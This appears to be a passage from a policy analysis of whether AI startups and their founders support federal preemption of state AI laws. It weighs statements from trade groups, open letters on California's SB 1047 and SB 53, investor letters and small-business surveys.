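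Engine stated its position most clearly in response to the White House's March 2026 framework. *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress* called "strong federal preemption" the "straightforward solution". When the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, Engine described it without endorsing or opposing it. The group asked for a bipartisan framework with consistent protections for consumers and consistent obligations for companies "developing and deploying AI". Engine therefore seems to want federal rules to replace the state ones and to cover deployers, whom the draft's preemption mostly left out.

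The American Innovators Network went further in 2025 by supporting a moratorium that came with no federal AI rules. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the network urged senators of both parties to back the "temporary pause" that Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was promoting, and said it would get supporters in all 50 states to contact their senators. It also promised to work with state lawmakers on model AI legislation in the meantime.

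When President Trump signed the order against state AI laws that December, the American Innovators Network applauded it and called the patchwork of state laws "an existential threat to Little Tech". But its *AIN Executive Order Statement* also accepts that states have "an important role to play in regulating AI use". The June draft later drew a similar line. That line would suit a startup that trains models, but the company with the hiring tool would still have to follow the laws of Illinois, New York City and Texas.

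NetChoice supports federal preemption too. It called the June 2026 draft "a great start" and praised it for creating a federal standard. It also asked for changes to the audit and data-sharing requirements because they might expose "entrepreneurs' trade secrets". The audits would have applied only to large developers, so few startups would have been at risk. In July NetChoice told the Federal Trade Commission that agency guidance could not replace "true legal preemption", and urged the commission to advise Congress on a national statutory framework.

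Chamber of Progress's position on preemption is unclear. It told Hochul that the RAISE Act lacked "a clear policy rationale", and it had called SB 1047 bad for startups, but an organisation could object to both bills and still want states to be free to pass better ones.

Y Combinator appears not to have endorsed preemption in its own name. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, listed it as a partner on the 2025 statement supporting the moratorium. Letting the group use its name while campaigning for the moratorium is real support, but a coalition partner need not agree with every position the coalition takes, and the statement quotes nobody from Y Combinator.

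### Y Combinator against the large platforms

Y Combinator has been much more outspoken about competition. In June 2026 it endorsed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill from Sens. Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota). The bill would stop the largest online platforms from unfairly favouring their own products, using the private data of businesses on the platform to copy them, or blocking those businesses from moving their data elsewhere. It covers only platforms that have at least $175 billion in average yearly revenue and reach about a third of American households or users. In a statement published with the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices*, Garry Tan supported the bill as a way to keep markets open to founders, so that "the market decides who wins".

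Chamber of Progress and NetChoice both signed a 10 June letter, published by the trade association ACT (2026), urging the Senate Judiciary Committee to reject the same bill. The signatories argued that startups depend on large platforms for security, payments and distribution, and that the bill would make those services riskier to offer and more expensive. Chamber of Progress also objected that the bill would give the Trump administration sweeping new enforcement powers, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026).

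Y Combinator had been on the same side as both associations over SB 1047, but on the platform bill they disagree about what is good for startups. Each side's position fits its interests. Google and Amazon help fund both associations, and Y Combinator's companies may have to compete with Google or Amazon.

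## What startup founders themselves have said

Founders have signed open letters about state AI laws, given statements to politicians, and spoken at an event sponsored by a lobby group. Pollsters have also surveyed small businesses in general. A signed letter shows that the signatories accepted its wording, but the organiser usually chose the wording and whom to approach. An individual statement gives one founder's reasons. Remarks at a sponsored event may be candid, but they come only from people who attended. Finding out how common a view is among startups would require a survey that asks a representative sample about preemption, and nobody appears to have published one.

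### The founders who opposed SB 1047

Press reports differ on how many people signed Y Combinator's June 2024 letter. Politico, which had the letter first, counted more than 140 founders. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, published that August, gives "more than 130". Both can be true, but Politico's figure is more precise. ITPro and Silicon Republic counted about 140 companies instead of founders, probably by mistake, since two co-founders of one company could each have signed.

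Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Politico that the letter was "grassroots" and had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". Bloomberg later said his job included "orchestrating a California pressure campaign" around the bill. Both descriptions can be true, because a policy team can organise a letter that founders are glad to sign. But 48 hours is not long to study a bill, and legislators amended this one the day before the letter came out, so some founders probably signed before they could have read the new text.

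Y Combinator had funded more than 4,000 companies by then, so the signatories represented less than 4 per cent of them even if each came from a different company. Their share of the companies still operating would be higher, since many had closed or been sold, and founders who missed the two-day deadline may also have agreed with the letter. The letter is good evidence that well over a hundred founders disliked SB 1047, but very weak evidence of what the others thought.

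The letter also was not about preemption. Y Combinator sent it to the chairs of two California Assembly committees, and according to ITPro the signatories welcomed the amendments legislators had already made. ITPro also spoke to a founder who hadn't signed, Simon Bain of the software company OmniIndex. He shared the letter's complaints but still wanted regulators to act, focusing instead on environmental damage and copyright infringement.

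In September 2024 another open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, collected 228 signatures through a web form. About a third of the signatories described themselves as founders or chief executives. Others were professors, engineers at Meta and Nvidia, think-tank staff, partners at Andreessen Horowitz and a senior director at Chamber of Progress. At least four people signed twice. The letter's central sentence warns of "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion", which repeats word for word an open letter that Andreessen Horowitz had released in June and that Fortune (2024) quoted.

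The comments that some founders added are more useful because they explain how the bill might have hurt a particular company. Cole Roberts of Tulip Trials, which applies AI in healthcare, wrote that the company could not do its work without open-source models. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech thought open models were the only way a small startup could compete with large companies. Both expected the indirect harm that Engine had predicted. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California, although the move would not have exempted a covered model that it offered in the state.

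Few of these comments address which level of government should regulate AI. William Tatum of Atlas 3DSS came closest when he objected to vague rules "from a single state". Nick Schifano of FastCatalog.ai, who also relied on open models, preferred "regulations targeting specific deployment circumstances". State laws on hiring tools and chatbots roughly fit that description, and these laws make up most of the patchwork.

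According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, groups representing the industry's largest companies had opposed SB 1047 since February 2024, while startups became more vocal around June. This timing doesn't mean the large companies recruited the startups. Founders rarely follow state bills from the start, and the Senate's vote in May gave them a reason to follow this one.

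### The founders who supported state rules

Besides Notion, the startups that backed SB 1047 included Imbue and Magic. Notion builds on other companies' models, but Imbue and Magic had trained their own, so they were more likely to reach the bill's thresholds one day. That makes it harder to dismiss their support as backing for rules that would apply only to other companies.

Three founders endorsed SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a September 2025 press release from Scott Wiener's office. Steve Newman, a technical co-founder of eight startups, including the one whose product became Google Docs, valued the information about risks that the law would reveal. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, similarly said the law would supply the evidence needed for "informed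 policy decisions about AI".

Drawing on his earlier work as a self-driving car engineer, Darius Emrani said that transparency had made that industry safer and could also speed up the safe deployment of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. His company, Scorecard, provides a platform for people who build these agents.

Two of the three might have reasons to favor safety rules. Elicit grew out of Ought, a nonprofit AI alignment lab that received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Scorecard sells tools for testing AI systems and could gain customers if testing became more common. Wiener's office also chose which statements to publish. Neither his press release nor Y Combinator's letter is a random sample of founders, and the release has only three names, compared with more than 140 on the letter.

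These three founders endorsed obligations for companies much larger than their own. SB 53 also set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. A founder could have supported the law for that reason alone, but none of the three mentioned CalCompute.

None of them mentioned Congress either. A founder can think the largest developers should publish their safety plans and still prefer that a single federal law require it.

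New York's RAISE Act does not seem to have attracted a comparable group of founders on either side. Investors opposed it in a letter in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, writing that they were proud to have backed the city's founders. The American Innovators Network also circulated a memo against the bill, but the network is a coalition of startups and venture firms, so its memo isn't evidence of what each startup thinks. City & State (2025) quoted the coalition as saying it would support "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications".

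Founders have been just as hard to find among the organised opponents of a federal moratorium. When Congress considered adding a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill in late 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations to oppose the ban, which it described as including parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and educators. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed, but it is long established and not a startup. Founders who dislike preemption may have less reason to organise, since no investor or trade association is asking them to.

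### The Axios roundtable

Axios held a discussion with startup executives in New York on 3 June 2026, the day before the sponsors of the Great American AI Act released their draft.

Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* names the American Innovators Network as the event's sponsor. Cameron Onumah, a senior adviser to the network, said in opening remarks that the network wanted "little tech" to have "a voice at the table". A year earlier, the network was urging senators to pause state AI regulation.

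Axios's first takeaway was that, without a national AI standard, complying with 50 states' rules could put small teams out of business before they grow. Two guests' remarks supported this. Josh Schwartz, chief executive of Phaselaw, said it was "nearly impossible" for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. John Dearie called a patchwork of 50 standards confusing and dangerous, but he runs an advocacy group, the Center for American Entrepreneurship, and was not there as a founder.

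The other executives talked mostly about different problems. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted startups to get access to frontier models before the public, in response to a worry that regulators would let large companies use them first. Dmitri Mirakyan of Creed complained that people use regulation to raise barriers to entry, but he thought the most valuable AI legislation would help workers change careers. Maya Gonimah of Thread AI described how engineers' work had changed, and Alex Blackwood of Mogul warned about companies going public too early.

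Axios quotes none of these five executives asking Congress to override state law, even though a group that campaigns for preemption sponsored the event. Some of them may well want Congress to do so, since Schwartz's complaint about privacy laws applies easily to AI laws, but the founders focused on other issues.

### Requests for preemption in founders' names

Organisations and investors have been much more explicit. The National Venture Capital Association (2025) wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on 26 June 2025, days before the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. The association expressed "strong support" for the moratorium on behalf of venture investors "and the entrepreneurs they support". It argued that conflicting state rules posed "existential risks" to early-stage companies, and that a moratorium should come with federal standards. The budget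 bill did not contain such standards.

The letter cites no survey, vote or consultation of those entrepreneurs. The phrase seems to be a standard opening, since the National Venture Capital Association (2024) had used it the previous August in a letter against SB 1047. When the association asked Newsom for a veto that September, it said instead that it represented "hundreds" of venture firms and portfolio companies (National Venture Capital Association, 2024).

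A venture firm's interests can differ from a founder's. The firm can hold shares in both a model developer and that developer's customers, and it can do well even if most of its companies fail, as long as one becomes enormous. A founder usually has only one company. If a state rule makes a large developer publish its safety tests, the investor may see a cost, while a founder who buys access to the model may find the information useful.

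Joe Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir and runs a venture firm. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, he supported overriding state laws that regulate "the math behind AI" but not those that punish harmful outcomes. He argued that large technology companies were "thrilled" by a patchwork of state laws that only they could afford to comply with. Yet Google and Meta appear alongside Andreessen Horowitz on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of organisations supporting the moratorium, so at least two of the largest companies seem to have preferred it to the patchwork.

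Other coalitions have made similar requests. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress for temporary preemption on behalf of its signatory organisations. A sign-on letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025) asked for the ten-year moratorium and stressed the position of businesses without in-house lawyers or technical staff. Both letters clearly state what the organisations want, but neither is a statement by founders.

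Advocates of preemption also cite individual startups. A commentary in Fortune gives the example of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company that reportedly budgeted $10,000 for compliance, faced costs of more than $344,000 per deployment, and later closed. But the commentary doesn't quote the founder or identify which state AI laws, if any, caused those costs, and a company that puts vehicles on public roads must follow many other safety rules.

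### What the surveys asked

Supporters of preemption most readily cite a figure from *Empowering Small Business* (2025), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Chamber's polling partner, Teneo Research, surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees online between 6 and 26 June 2025. It asked owners whether they worried that complying with different laws "on privacy, AI, and technology" in states where they were not headquartered would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs. Sixty-five per cent agreed, 14 percentage points more than a year earlier.

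Very few of those businesses resemble an AI startup. Of those that used AI, 63 per cent relied mostly or entirely on tools from other companies, and only 8 per cent mostly or entirely built their own. Both businesses that the Chamber profiled were coffee roasters. The respondents may also have been unusually keen on new technology, because 37 per cent of them used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform, which seems high for ordinary small businesses.

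The wording is also a problem, because owners could only agree or disagree with a statement that linked different state laws to higher costs and covered privacy and technology laws in general. The original report used the result to argue for a national privacy law, describing it as concern about "multiple out-of-state privacy laws". In a November 2025 article for the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) described the same result as concern about "conflicting AI laws and regulations at the state and local level". Owners' answers to this one statement can't show how much they worried about AI laws or privacy laws separately.

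The Chamber wants a national framework to preempt comprehensive state AI laws, but its published results include no question about preemption. An owner who dreads the paperwork might want Congress to override state laws, or might prefer that small companies be exempt or that states copy each other's rules. The owner might also decide that the protections are worth the paperwork. Even an owner who wants federal action may reject a moratorium that replaces state laws with nothing.

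Small Business Majority, an advocacy group often at odds with the Chamber, polled 247 owners in its own network between January and March 2026 for *Voice of Main Street* (2026). Asked what concerned them about AI tools from outside companies, 31 per cent chose compliance or legal risks, compared with 60 per cent for accuracy and 58 per cent for data privacy. That suggests legal risk is not the main concern for small businesses that buy AI tools. But the poll is no better as a guide to startups, because the software and internet category rounded to zero per cent of the sample and 36 per cent of the owners did not use AI.

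Small Business Majority didn't ask about preemption either, but 61 per cent of the owners it surveyed agreed that their state should strengthen its anti-monopoly laws and enforce them better. Most owners evidently don't object to state regulation when they expect it to restrain larger competitors.

Voters' answers on preemption depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, and the polling firm YouGov asked whether Congress should use a defence spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Fifty-seven per cent were against it and 19 per cent in favour. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, reported that 76 per cent of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development and that 69 per cent thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for startups to compete. The 69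 per cent figure reflects the views of voters rather than those of startups.

A bill in Congress, the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act, would gather better information by ordering a study of small AI businesses from first funding to sale. Its sponsors are Reps. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. Engine endorsed it around March 2026, and its executive director, Kate Tummarello, said lawmakers needed "a firm grasp of the realities faced by AI startups". The study would have to cover early funding, tax credits, accelerators, acquisitions and the effects of regulation, but not whether startups want Congress to override state laws. Researchers could easily ask that if they interviewed founders about regulation.
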